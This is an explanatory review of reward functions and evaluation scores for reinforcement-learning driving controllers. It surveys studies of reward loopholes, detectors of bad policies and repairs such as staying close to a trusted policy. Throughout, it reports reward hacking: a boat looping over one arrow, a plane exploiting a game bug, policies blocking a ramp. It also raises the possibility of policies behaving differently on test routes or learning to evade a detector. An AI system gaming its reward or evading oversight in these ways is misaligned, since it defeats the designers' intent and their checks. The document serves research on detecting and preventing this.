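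They applied this to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 controller by Cai and colleagues for driving among pedestrians. Its reward deducts 0.1 points for each tenth of a second and another 0.1 for each step with acceleration or braking. Hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle at v m/s costs 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points. On a 40-metre route, the three drives earn:

| Drive | Return |
|---|---|
| Arrives safely after 29.6 seconds | −31.4 |
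| Stays parked until the 120-second limit | −120 |
| Crashes halfway at 1.35 m/s | −2,341.9 |

N is therefore 2,221.9 / 88.6, or about 25.1, and the distance per collision is 25.6 × 40 metres, or about 1.02 km. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, which omits the effect of speed, but the final result of 1.02 km is correct.)

The LeTS-Drive reward was the strictest of the nine for which Knox and colleagues could calculate the collision rate at which driving earns no more than parking. For comparison, they estimated how far different groups of American drivers travel per police-reported collision. Drivers aged 50 to 60 were the safest, and those aged 16 or 17 were the least safe. The researchers multiplied the risk for sober 16- and 17-year-olds by 37 to estimate the risk for drunk drivers of the same age. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving still earns more than parking for a policy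 that crashes about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers. This ratio implies roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenagers and 75,000 km for the sober ones. A reward of 1 point per metre would need a collision penalty of about 2 million points for driving to break even with parking at the drunk teenagers' collision rate.

The human figures leave out minor bumps that nobody reports to the police, while a simulator registers every contact. This difference makes the comparison rough, but it can hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

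The indifference point also depends on details unrelated to safety. If LeTS-Drive's time limit were 60 seconds instead of 120, the parked car would lose only 60 points, and the distance per collision would rise from 1.02 to 3.2 km. A designer who changes the time limit to speed up training therefore also changes how much risk the reward allows.

One objection to the check is that a policy crashes constantly early in training, so a realistic crash penalty would teach it to stay parked. Jaeger and colleagues kept their crash penalty small for this reason. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the penalty that works in training depends on how well the policy already drives, while the risk that people accept does not. They think a lenient penalty can temporarily help the policy learn, but should not define the task.

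### What the checks found in published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They worked out the full reward for ten of the publications, usually by writing to the researchers.

| Check | Result |
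|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 rewards clearly contain shaping, and 2 more arguably do |
| Preference order | 7 of 9 rank the crash above the parked car |
| Indifference point | None of 9 requires safer driving than the drunk teenager's |
| Missing term | All 10 lack at least one outcome that matters |
| Trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process had used it |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 publications left something out |

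Eight of the ten rewards examined in full contain shaping. None of those eight publications separated the shaping from the rest of the reward or guaranteed that it was harmless. Only three reported the return their policies achieved. Without the return, a reader who sees frequent collisions can't tell whether the policy failed to learn or learned exactly what the reward encouraged.

The results differ in how much judgement they involve. The finding on missing terms depends on Knox and colleagues' own list of what matters, which includes fuel, wear on the car, passenger experience and effects on people outside it. The finding on preference order depends on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but the margins are wide. Under the reward of CIRL, a 2018 controller, the crash earns 16,900 points and the parked car 0. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where road safety standards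 do not apply.

They found no blatant loopholes like the one that rewarded a bicycle for riding in circles. They suggest that trial and error had already removed such loopholes, since a designer who watches a car drive in circles will change the reward.

### Later rewards, and the scores themselves

The survey covers rewards published up to 2020, but the same arithmetic works for some of the newer rewards described earlier. The values in the table are based on a 1 km route for Roach, a crash after five seconds for CaRL in nuPlan, and no deductions for small faults. The last column gives the crash rate above which a policy earns more by parking than by driving.

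| Reward | Crash | Parked | Safe arrival | Crashes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 826 | −1 | 1,667 | Every drive |
| CaRL in CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 | Every drive |
| CaRL in nuPlan | 40 | 60 | 100 | 2 in 3 drives |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, lower penalty | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 in 5 drives |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, higher penalty | −4 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 5 drives |

Three of the five rewards rank the parked car above the crash, compared with only two of the nine older ones. CaRL's reward does better on this first check than most of the older ones because it gives credit for progress along the route and contains little shaping. None of the five limits crashes to anything close to the human rate, but the policies crash far less often than these limits allow because a crash also forfeits the rest of the route. Five rewards are also too few to count as a survey.

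Evaluation scores can fail the second check too. If a car hits another vehicle halfway along a CARLA route and gets no further, its DS is 50 × 0.59, or about 29, while a parked car scores 0. nuPlan's CLS is zero for both. Only PDMS ranks the parked car higher, as people would. A plan that hits a road user scores 0, and a plan to stay parked scores 7/12, or about 0.58, if it is otherwise faultless.

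Knox and colleagues give another example, about progress. One car always stops exactly halfway, and another reaches the destination on half of its trips and never sets out on the rest. Both complete half of the route on average, so their average reward for the share of the route completed is the same, and so is their DS. Knox and colleagues would prefer the service that cancels half of its trips to the one that always drops them off halfway.

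### Reward and score during training

During training, a designer can save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and grade each one with the evaluation score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds a comparison between reward and evaluation score into a set of small test worlds. The learning algorithm receives a reward, while a second formula that it has no access to measures what the designers want.

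One of these worlds is a boat race modelled on CoastRunners. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, and the hidden formula measures how far it has travelled clockwise around the track. By moving back and forth over one arrow, the boat earns as much reward as it would by racing but makes no progress. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, and both earned high visible reward but scored poorly on the hidden formula in the worlds where the reward and the formula differ.

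The table shows two invented training runs for a driving controller. In both runs, neither the reward nor the score has a term for the speed limit.

| Training steps (millions) | Run A: reward | Run A: score | Run B: reward | Run B: score | Run B: time spent speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2% |
| 20 | 55 | 44 | 55 | 44 | 5% |
| 30 | 66 | 52 | 66 | 52 | 12% |
| 40 | 72 | 47 | 72 | 57 | 21% |
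| 50 | 76 | 39 | 76 | 60 | 30% |

In run A, the reward keeps rising after 30 million steps but the score falls. That is the warning sign. One way to measure it is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The five checkpoints of run A form ten pairs. Reward and score rank six pairs in the same order and four in opposite orders, so τ is 0.2. For the last three checkpoints alone, τ is −1. Early progress hides the later decline when all five checkpoints are included, so the designer should calculate τ over recent checkpoints.

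A single drop in score may be chance. Repeated tests of one planner on Bench2Drive varied by about 5 points, so the drop from 52 to 47 is weak evidence by itself, but the drop from 52 to 39 is harder to explain by chance. A designer who keeps the checkpoint that scored 52 should test it again on new routes, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.

Comparing individual drives from one checkpoint can miss a mismatch that shows up when average scores are compared across checkpoints. Pan and colleagues compared 30 runs from each of two checkpoints, one saved in the first 1 per cent of training and the other at the highest training reward. In most of their tasks, runs with a higher reward also had a higher evaluation score. This correlation was weaker at the later checkpoint but still high, even in tasks where training had lowered the average evaluation score. This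 is probably because chance events affect the reward and the evaluation score in the same way. For example, a car that gets stuck in a jam does badly on both, whatever style of driving the policy has learned.

Run B would pass every comparison of this kind. Its τ is 1, yet the car goes from speeding 2 per cent of the time to speeding 30 per cent of the time. Suppose that a drive is really worth U points, and that both formulas overvalue it by the same amount, e:

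reward − score = (U + e) − (U + e) = 0

The difference is zero however large e is. The same applies to the crash and the parked car, which CaRL's CARLA reward and DS both rank the wrong way round. A designer who trains directly on the evaluation score cannot detect a mismatch this way, because there is no second formula to compare.

A score also describes performance only under the test conditions. Leike and colleagues cite the diesel cars that changed their behaviour when they detected an emissions test. A learned policy could similarly behave differently on test routes without anyone programming it to, if its input there differs from its input elsewhere.

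### Examining the finished policy

A designer can find a flaw that the reward and the score share only with information from outside both formulas. Examples are the speeding column in the table and the wobble that Zhu and colleagues measured in planned paths. Such measures are easy to calculate from recorded drives, but someone has to think of them first.

Watching the drives can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. In the Riverraid game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score for evaluation. Larger networks flew better and scored higher, so the reward appeared harmless, but some policies exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. The halted plane earned a high reward because it survived without shooting.

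Watching a controller drive works less well for finding rare faults. If a fault occurs in 1 drive out of 100, someone who watches 50 drives has a 39 per cent chance of seeing it. Even a long record without a crash is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. As a rule of thumb, a car must drive about 225,000 km without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes less than once in 75,000 km.

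When a designer sees bad driving, the fourth check helps show whether the reward caused it. The designer calculates the return of the observed drive, then changes the drive just enough to remove the fault and calculates the return again. If the faulty version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. Jaritz and colleagues noticed that their racing cars stayed near the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line through bends. Their reward subtracted points for distance from the middle, so at the same speed and heading, a car lost reward by moving to the inside of a bend.

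Another test is to grade the same drives again with different weights. In this invented example, two planners complete every nuPlan drive with full marks for the gates, time to collision and comfort:

| | Progress (weight 5) | Speed-limit compliance (weight 4) | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 94.7 |
| Planner B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 94.1 |

Planner A leads only because progress has the larger weight. If the weight on compliance were above 5, planner B would lead. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily the designer chooses to weight speeding, not on a general difference in quality. The test requires the separate subscores for every drive. It can't include an outcome that nobody recorded, and it doesn't show how either planner would drive after training with the new weights.

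### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

All of these tests need a score, or a person who examines the drives. Pan and colleagues point out that in real traffic the true outcome may be available only occasionally, or not at all. They therefore set up a detection task called Polynomaly, in which a program must identify bad policies without seeing their scores. The program receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best, and judges other policies against it.

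Their detectors work as follows:

1. The unknown policy controls the cars in simulation, for 270 steps per run in the traffic tasks.
2. Every ten steps, the detector works out how likely each action is under the unknown policy, and how likely it would be if the trusted policy were in the same situation.
3. It calculates a distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. It combines the distances from the whole run into one number, using either their mean or their range. A high number suggests a bad policy.

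One of the distances is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define for this purpose as half the sum of (√p − √q)² over all actions, where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to the same action. If the trusted policy merges into a gap with probability 0.9, the unknown policy merges with probability 0.1, and both otherwise wait, the distance is 0.4. It is 0 when the policies agree and 1 when they have no action in common. The other distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

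The table gives the chance that a detector assigns a higher number to a randomly chosen bad policy than to a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Bad policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed counts only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
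| Merge, speed replaces commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one task. In the parked-car experiment (third row), one detector did barely better than guessing and the best reached 71 per cent. No detector is best on every task, so a designer who faces an unknown flaw would not know which to choose.

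Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines the share of bad policies that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. All three detectors reach 0.824 for the merge with wrong weights. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, because it would catch every bad policy and 70 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Pan and colleagues also chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest F-1 score on the labelled policies, which a designer without labels could not do.

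Distance from a trusted policy is also an imperfect sign of bad driving, because a policy that drives much better than the trusted one is far from it too. The benchmark contains only 74 policies, and one researcher labelled them all. Pan and colleagues suggest that designers might eventually add a detector to the training objective, but warn that the detector would then have to withstand a policy that learns to evade it.

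### Tuning a reward by watching one algorithm

After finding a fault, designers usually change the reward, train again and check whether the driving has improved. This can produce a reward that works only with the algorithm they were watching. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how serious this risk is. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

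Booth and colleagues used a test task set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An animal lives for 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 such rewards, ran each ten times under several training settings, and ranked the rewards by total score during training. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

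| What changed between the two rankings | Number of rewards | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm, six pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

How well a reward did under one setting barely predicted how well it would do under another. In the most extreme case, one reward produced a total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When Booth and colleagues repeated that comparison 30 times, the gap shrank to roughly 139,000 against 15,000, which is still large. Some shrinkage was expected because they had picked the most extreme result to repeat.

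Random variation between runs also pushes τ towards zero, and ten runs per reward do not remove all of it. The total covers all of training, so a reward that led to good behaviour slowly ranks below one that led to it quickly. The experiment therefore shows that a reward's usefulness for learning depends on the setting, but not that the finished policies would differ as much.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, to design a reward for the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could win a bonus for a good result. Participants tried four rewards on average. Almost all participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

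To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on every reward that each participant had tried. They counted a final reward as overfitted if a reward the participant had rejected did much better with at least one of the algorithms. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants to whom the test applied (68 per cent). The criterion is loose, because it counts a final reward as overfitted even if it was the better choice for the other two algorithms. Still, some of the differences were very large. One participant rejected a reward that led to a total score of 138,092 with one of the algorithms and chose one that led to 1,031.

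Separately, 53 per cent of the final rewards did not describe the task correctly for every placement of food and water. Most participants had rated how good each condition was without considering how the points would add up over time. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both hungry and thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The second check would have exposed the mistake before any training, because it requires the designer to add up the points over a whole run.

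The study used only one task, which was far simpler than driving. But a similar reversal occurred in driving when Jaeger and colleagues increased the number of samples per policy update, and their plain reward overtook the Roach reward. A designer who had tried only the smaller number would have rejected the plain reward. Training with each candidate reward under at least two settings exposes this kind of dependence, but takes twice the computation.

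## How rewards and scores are brought closer together

A designer who has found a mismatch can write a new reward that follows the score more closely, or have a program learn one from the score. The designer can also leave the reward formula as it is and instead keep the policy close to one that people already trust, change the score, or set limits that the policy must stay within. These repairs differ in what the designer has to supply and in whether they narrow the gap between reward and score or the gap between score and intended driving.

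### Building the reward from the score

CaRL's reward, r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T, follows DS closely. The car earns points for progress along the route, fewer while it commits minor faults, and none after a serious one. Jaeger and colleagues treat the individual faults in CARLA as follows:

| Fault | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Collision or red light | The drive ends and the car loses 1 point |
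| Running a stop sign, leaving the road, straying 30 metres from the route, standing for 90 seconds | The drive ends |
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | Factor of 0 |
| Driving off the lane centre | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Coming within one second of a collision | Factor of 0.5 for the next 50 seconds |
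| Exceeding n of six comfort limits | Factor of 1 − n/12 for the next 50 seconds |

The next table gives worked examples of three steps from different moments of one drive. The route is 1 km long, the speed limit is 30 km/h, and each step lasts a tenth of a second.

| What the car does | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Covers 0.8 metres at 28.8 km/h in the lane centre | 0.08 × 1 | 0.08 |
| Covers 1 metre at 36 km/h, halfway between the centre and the marking | 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 | 0.0125 |
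| Covers half a metre and hits a car that it was already too close to | 0.05 × 0.5 − 1 | −0.975 |

The 1-point deduction is only a small part of what the car loses by crashing. If it had driven on at 0.08 points per step, its later rewards would have had a discounted value of about 0.08 / (1 − 0.99) = 8 points. The deduction is kept small so that a controller early in training doesn't learn to stay parked. If it were 10 points, a car on this route would have to drive 100 metres before crashing to earn as much reward as a parked one.

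The penalties for discomfort and for coming too close last 50 seconds because they multiply the reward for progress, which is already zero when the car is stationary. Without the extension, a car could brake violently to a halt and lose almost no reward. The extension introduces another possible shortcut, in which a car waits for 50 seconds and then drives on at the full reward rate. Discounting removes the incentive to do this, since a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one.

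One of the three principles behind Jaeger and colleagues' design is that the total reward is finite, so a car can't keep collecting points by waiting at lights, as Roach did. Another is that the reward specifies what the car should achieve and leaves the method to the policy, so no hand-written planner sets a target speed or position. The lane-position factor is a partial exception. Without it, the policy still learned to drive but ignored lanes. In nuPlan, they had to allow half a metre of deviation without penalty, because parked cars can make the middle of the lane a bad place to drive.

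The remaining principle is that the best policy under the reward should also be the best under the score. A drive that completes the route without any fault earns 100 points and a DS of 100. (The match isn't exact, because a car that keeps to the speed limit can still lose DS for being slower than the traffic.) The principle says nothing about how the two formulas rank imperfect drives:

| Drive | Reward | DS |
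|---|---|---|
| Hits a vehicle after 20% of the route, then finishes if the test lets it drive on | 19 | 59 |
| Covers half the route without fault, then stops for good | 50 | 50 |

The car that stops gets a higher reward than the car that crashes but a lower DS, so a policy that still makes driving mistakes may learn to be more cautious than the score requires.

### What the CaRL reward achieved

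| Training in CARLA | DS |
|---|---|
| 10 million steps, mini-batches of 256 | 21 |
| 10 million steps, mini-batches of 1,024 | 38 |
| The same, after changes to the network and its input | 31 |
| 300 million steps, mini-batches of 16,384 | 64 |

On the same routes, the rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73, and PlanT, a network trained to imitate PDM-Lite, scored 62. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, and Think2Drive scored 7.

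CaRL scored 42 points higher than Roach, but it also trained on 30 times as many steps, so the lead cannot be attributed to the reward alone. The fairest comparison gives each reward the mini-batch size that suits it better. In that comparison, CaRL's plain reward scored 38 and Roach's scored 34, a difference that could be chance, since the standard deviations over five runs were 3 and 7. The stronger argument for the plain reward is that it kept working when Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batches, which made the long training run practical. They did not train the Roach reward at the largest scale.

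For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues added the survival bonus described earlier. They also trained a version whose reward adds terms for progress, time to collision, speeding and comfort, with the same relative weights as CLS, instead of multiplying progress by factors for the other three.

| Controller | CLS, recorded traffic | CLS, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL with the score's weights | 93.9 | 93.1 |
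| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 92.8 | 92.1 |

With the copied weights, CaRL's score rose above the rule-based planner's in both kinds of traffic. Its comfort score among recorded vehicles rose from 89 to 97, while its collision score hardly changed. Longer training may explain part of the gain, because this version trained for 1 billion steps instead of 500 million.

The same change made driving worse in preliminary CARLA experiments, which shows that a reward can match the score's weights exactly and still be a poor one to learn from. A parked car gets full marks for time to collision, speed and comfort, which make up 11 of the 16 points, so a policy early in training gains little by moving. In nuPlan, the car starts at the human driver's speed, and replayed vehicles may run into it if it stops. Both features help the policy learn to keep driving.

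Matching the score can also move a reward away from the intended driving. In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues removed the penalties for red lights and stop signs. CLS does not count these faults, and the recorded human drivers often commit them, partly because of label errors. In CARLA, the reward includes penalties that DS lacks, but the comfort limits are loose because the team had no human data for CARLA's vehicle physics. They allow braking at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, compared with 4.05 m/s² in nuPlan.

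The main drawback of this fix is the computation it requires. At full scale, crashes of the CARLA simulator roughly doubled the training time. CaRL also receives exact positions from the simulator, and Jaeger and colleagues leave transferring it to real cars for future work.

### Learning the reward from the score

Someone has to write a reward like CaRL's by hand. Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called LR4GPM that learns the reward from the final score instead. They tested it on SMARTS, a driving simulation platform, with the score from a competition held at a conference in 2020. On the loop-shaped road that they used, the score is

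score = 0.4 × A × (1 − B) + 0.1 × (1 − C) + 0.5 × D

A is the share of drives the car completes without a serious fault such as a crash. B is its average driving time as a share of the maximum. C is its average distance from the lane centre as a share of half the road's width, and D is the average share of the route it covers. Rewards given at each step cannot add up to exactly this score, because the formula multiplies two averages taken over many drives.

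LR4GPM works in rounds:

1. The program draws sets of 20 stored drives and calculates the real score of each set.
2. A neural network, the reward network, gives every step of every drive one or more numbers. The program adds these up over each drive, averages the totals over the set, and feeds the result into a polynomial that predicts the set's score.
3. The program adjusts the network and the polynomial to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and real scores.
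4. The policy trains on the network's numbers to raise the predicted score.
5. At the end of the round, the program makes 16 slightly different versions of the policy, tests them on the real score and keeps the best. New drives by that version go into the store.

Each score covers a whole set of steps, so the reward network has to infer each step's contribution from differences between sets. If sets with many swerves score lower than similar sets without them, the network predicts the scores most accurately by giving swerves low rewards. Its predictions only need to be accurate for drives like the current policy's, so the program keeps refreshing the store. To concentrate on good driving, the program draws 84 sets at a time and discards the 20 with the lowest scores.

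Qian and colleagues compared the learned reward with the hand-written rewards of the competition's winner and runner-up, using the same basic learning algorithm for all three. The learned reward led to the highest score, but they show the result as learning curves and do not state the margin. Two simpler methods did worse. One learned a reward with only one number per step, and the other adjusted the policy directly from the final score, without step rewards.

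The driving evidence covers only one car on one type of road. In simulated walking and running tasks that already had a detailed reward, LR4GPM came close to ordinary training but did not beat it. It did better in a reaching task with sparse rewards, which suggests that the method is most useful when rewards come too rarely to guide learning.

A learned reward is also harder to inspect than a written one. Knox and colleagues' checks require calculating the reward for a crash or a parked car. With a neural network, a designer can do this only by running it on examples, and the results change from round to round. Testing 16 versions of the policy in every round also takes many additional drives, which is practical only in a fast simulator.

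LR4GPM doesn't correct faults in the score itself. In this invented example, the hasty policy fails on twice as many drives as the careful one but gets the higher score:

| | Careful policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Drives completed without a serious fault, A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Driving time, B | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Distance from the lane centre, C | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of the route covered, D | 0.95 | 0.90 |
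| Score | 0.745 | 0.764 |

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a policy that people already find acceptable. They call a training reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that this trusted policy visits. The true reward can be any measure of what people care about, and the learning algorithm has no access to it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

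Requiring correlation excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the trusted policy sets a clear but low threshold. The policy that blocked the ramp in the merging experiment clearly counts as reward hacking, but a policy that did slightly better than the trusted one would not, even if it used a shortcut and fell well short of what was possible.

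The repair subtracts a penalty from the return for visiting different situations from those that the trusted policy visits:

objective = return − λ√χ²

χ² = sum of (new share − trusted share)² / trusted share

The shares come from each policy's occupancy measure, and the sum runs over every combination of situation and action. Because the formula divides by the trusted share, a large increase in something the trusted policy rarely does carries a very large penalty. Each row of the table divides a car's time into the named behaviour and everything else.

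| Behaviour | Trusted share | New share | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on the ramp | 1% | 50% | 4.92 |
| Driving slowly | 40% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Standing on the ramp | 1% | 0% | 0.10 |

The theory also specifies how strong the penalty should be:

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the training reward under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between the training reward and the true one. If r is 0.8, λ is 0.6σ. Standing on the ramp half the time then costs about 3 standard deviations of reward, and driving slowly a little more often costs about 0.12. As Liu and colleagues explain in their 2026 extension of this work, a weakly correlated reward calls for staying closer to the trusted policy.

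With this penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues can prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Measured in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in training reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

If a controller raises its training reward by 0.18 by driving slowly more often, its true reward must rise by at least (0.18 − 0.12) / 0.8, or about 0.07. If it raises its training reward by 2 by standing on the ramp, the lower bound on the change in true reward is about −1.2, so a large loss is still possible.

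Nobody can list every situation a car might encounter, so in practice a second neural network learns to distinguish situations visited by one policy from those visited by the other. The more typical a situation is of the new policy, the more the program deducts from that policy's reward.

A simpler and more common method compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation, but small differences can add up over many steps. Suppose a car's chance of stopping permanently increases from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per step. The action probabilities hardly change, yet the chance that the car has stopped after 1,000 steps rises from 10 to 63 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

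The table gives their results for the merging experiment. Each figure is the median negative total commute time, in thousands, from five training runs.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 |
| Trained on average speed, penalty on situations | −2.18 |
| Trained on average speed, penalty on situations and actions together | −1.15 |
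| Trained on commute time | −0.93 |

The penalty on situations and actions together produced 84 per cent of the improvement that came from training on commute time, and the simpler penalty on action probabilities produced 73 per cent. The simpler penalty's theoretical weakness therefore made little difference on this road. It mattered more in the COVID and insulin tasks, where the simpler penalty produced no improvement over the trusted policy.

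These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and report the one with the best true reward. A designer without access to the true reward could not choose this way. The formula for λ doesn't fully solve the problem, since it requires the correlation with the true reward, which the designer would have to estimate, for instance by having people grade a sample of the trusted policy's drives.

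### When the trusted policy is poor

The guarantee is only that a policy that passes the test in the formula won't be worse than the trusted policy. The new policy is therefore nearly the best possible if the trusted policy is, but it may still drive badly if the trusted policy does.

How much the new policy can improve depends on what is wrong with the trusted one. Dropping a bad habit incurs only a small penalty, as the last row of the √χ² table shows, but learning a missing skill may be impossible. If the trusted policy never overtakes, its share for overtaking is zero, and the formula divides by zero. The guarantee then covers only policies that never overtake either, so a car behind a broken-down lorry would have to keep waiting. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct small examples in which a better policy exists within the permitted situations, but the penalty outweighs every possible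 gain.

A trusted policy with narrow experience can also make the training reward look better than it is, as the human-like drivers did for average speed. If the policy never drives near pedestrians, for example, its drives can't show how well the reward works there.

ReCogDrive's imitation term is a related repair that pulls the planner towards the version that had only copied people. Laidlaw and colleagues show that penalties on actions and on visited situations are equivalent when each drive has only one decision, as in NAVSIM, where the planner makes one plan per scene. They are no longer equivalent once a car plans repeatedly and its earlier plans determine what it meets next. This may be one reason the imitation term did not prevent the losses Zhu and colleagues measured in playback, though nobody has tested this explanation.

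### Changing the score or setting limits

If the score omits something important, the most direct fix is to add a term for it. The designer then has to decide whether the new term is a gate or part of the weighted average, where its threshold lies and how much weight it gets. A weighted average of n terms has n − 1 independent ratios between its weights, so PDMS has two and its extended version, EPDMS, has four.

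Adding new terms also changes the influence of the old ones. Progress has a weight of 5 in both formulas, but its share of the average fell from 42 per cent (5/12) in PDMS to 31 per cent (5/16) in EPDMS. The combined share of the comfort terms rose from 17 to 25 per cent.

A hard constraint avoids some of this weighing. The designer sets a limit, such as one crash per 1,000 km, instead of choosing how many points to deduct for a crash, and the algorithm searches for the policy that makes the most progress within that limit. Such a limit is easier to discuss than a weight because it refers to something observable. But as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, constraints only move the difficulty of designing a reward to the choice of constraints and weights. The designer still has to decide which faults to limit and how strictly, and the policy can still do anything the limits don't cover.

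Strict limits are also hard to verify. CaRL's 300 million training steps amount to roughly 8,300 hours of driving, or about 137,000 km at its test speed. That is less than the 225,000 crash-free kilometres needed to show that a car crashes less often than a sober teenager. CaRL's rule that a collision ends the drive is easier to apply because it doesn't require estimating a collision rate. The rule penalizes each collision but doesn't cap how many occur.

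The shortcuts that a policy's designers can exploit also depend on how much of the score they can see. CARLA's secret test routes prevent entrants from memorising junctions, but they did not prevent early stopping, because the scoring formula was public. To guard against that kind of shortcut, organisers would have to withhold some of the formula's terms or weights.

Zhu and colleagues rescored planners with EPDMS, which includes terms that PDMS lacks. The planners had mostly trained on PDMS or close variants of it, so the extra terms partly tested them on criteria not used in training. Most of DiffusionDriveV2's apparent advantage disappeared under the new score.

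When scoring weights are hidden, designers can't work on a fault they don't know counts, and outsiders can't check whether the weights are reasonable. The weights also become less secret over time, because every result the organisers return reveals something about the scoring. The CarLLaVA team learned about good stopping distances by submitting the same car with four different settings. Limiting the number of submissions slows this down.

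Revising a public score is more transparent, but it happens only after the old score has caused harm. CARLA's new penalty formula removed most of the incentive to stop early, but old and new results can no longer be compared. A revised score also becomes a new target as soon as it is public. Ang and colleagues have already added a step to their planner to favour consistency between plans, which EPDMS measures.

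### Which gap each repair narrows

| Repair | Gap between reward and score | Gap between score and intended driving | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the reward from the score | Narrows | Unchanged | A formula that a beginner can learn from |
| Learn the reward from the score | Narrows | Unchanged | Many scored drives |
| Stay close to a trusted policy | Unchanged, but does less harm | Unchanged, but does less harm | A good policy and an estimate of the correlation |
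| Change the score | Widens until the reward follows | Narrows if the new terms are well chosen | Terms, thresholds and weights |
| Add hard constraints | Depends on whether the score counts the same faults | Unchanged, but limits the faults named | Limits and enough driving to check them |

CaRL's penalties for speeding and discomfort don't fit neatly into the table, because they deliberately make the reward less like DS. They don't improve CaRL's ranking by DS, so a team that cares only about its rank has no reason to include them.

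Staying close to a trusted policy is the only one of these repairs that offers some protection against unforeseen faults. A policy that has to visit the same situations as careful human drivers will mostly keep their good habits, including those that are not part of any formula. However, this constraint also rules out improvements that would take the policy into unfamiliar situations.

A designer who knows that the score is missing a term should add it before rebuilding the reward to match, because training harder on a flawed score can make the driving worse.
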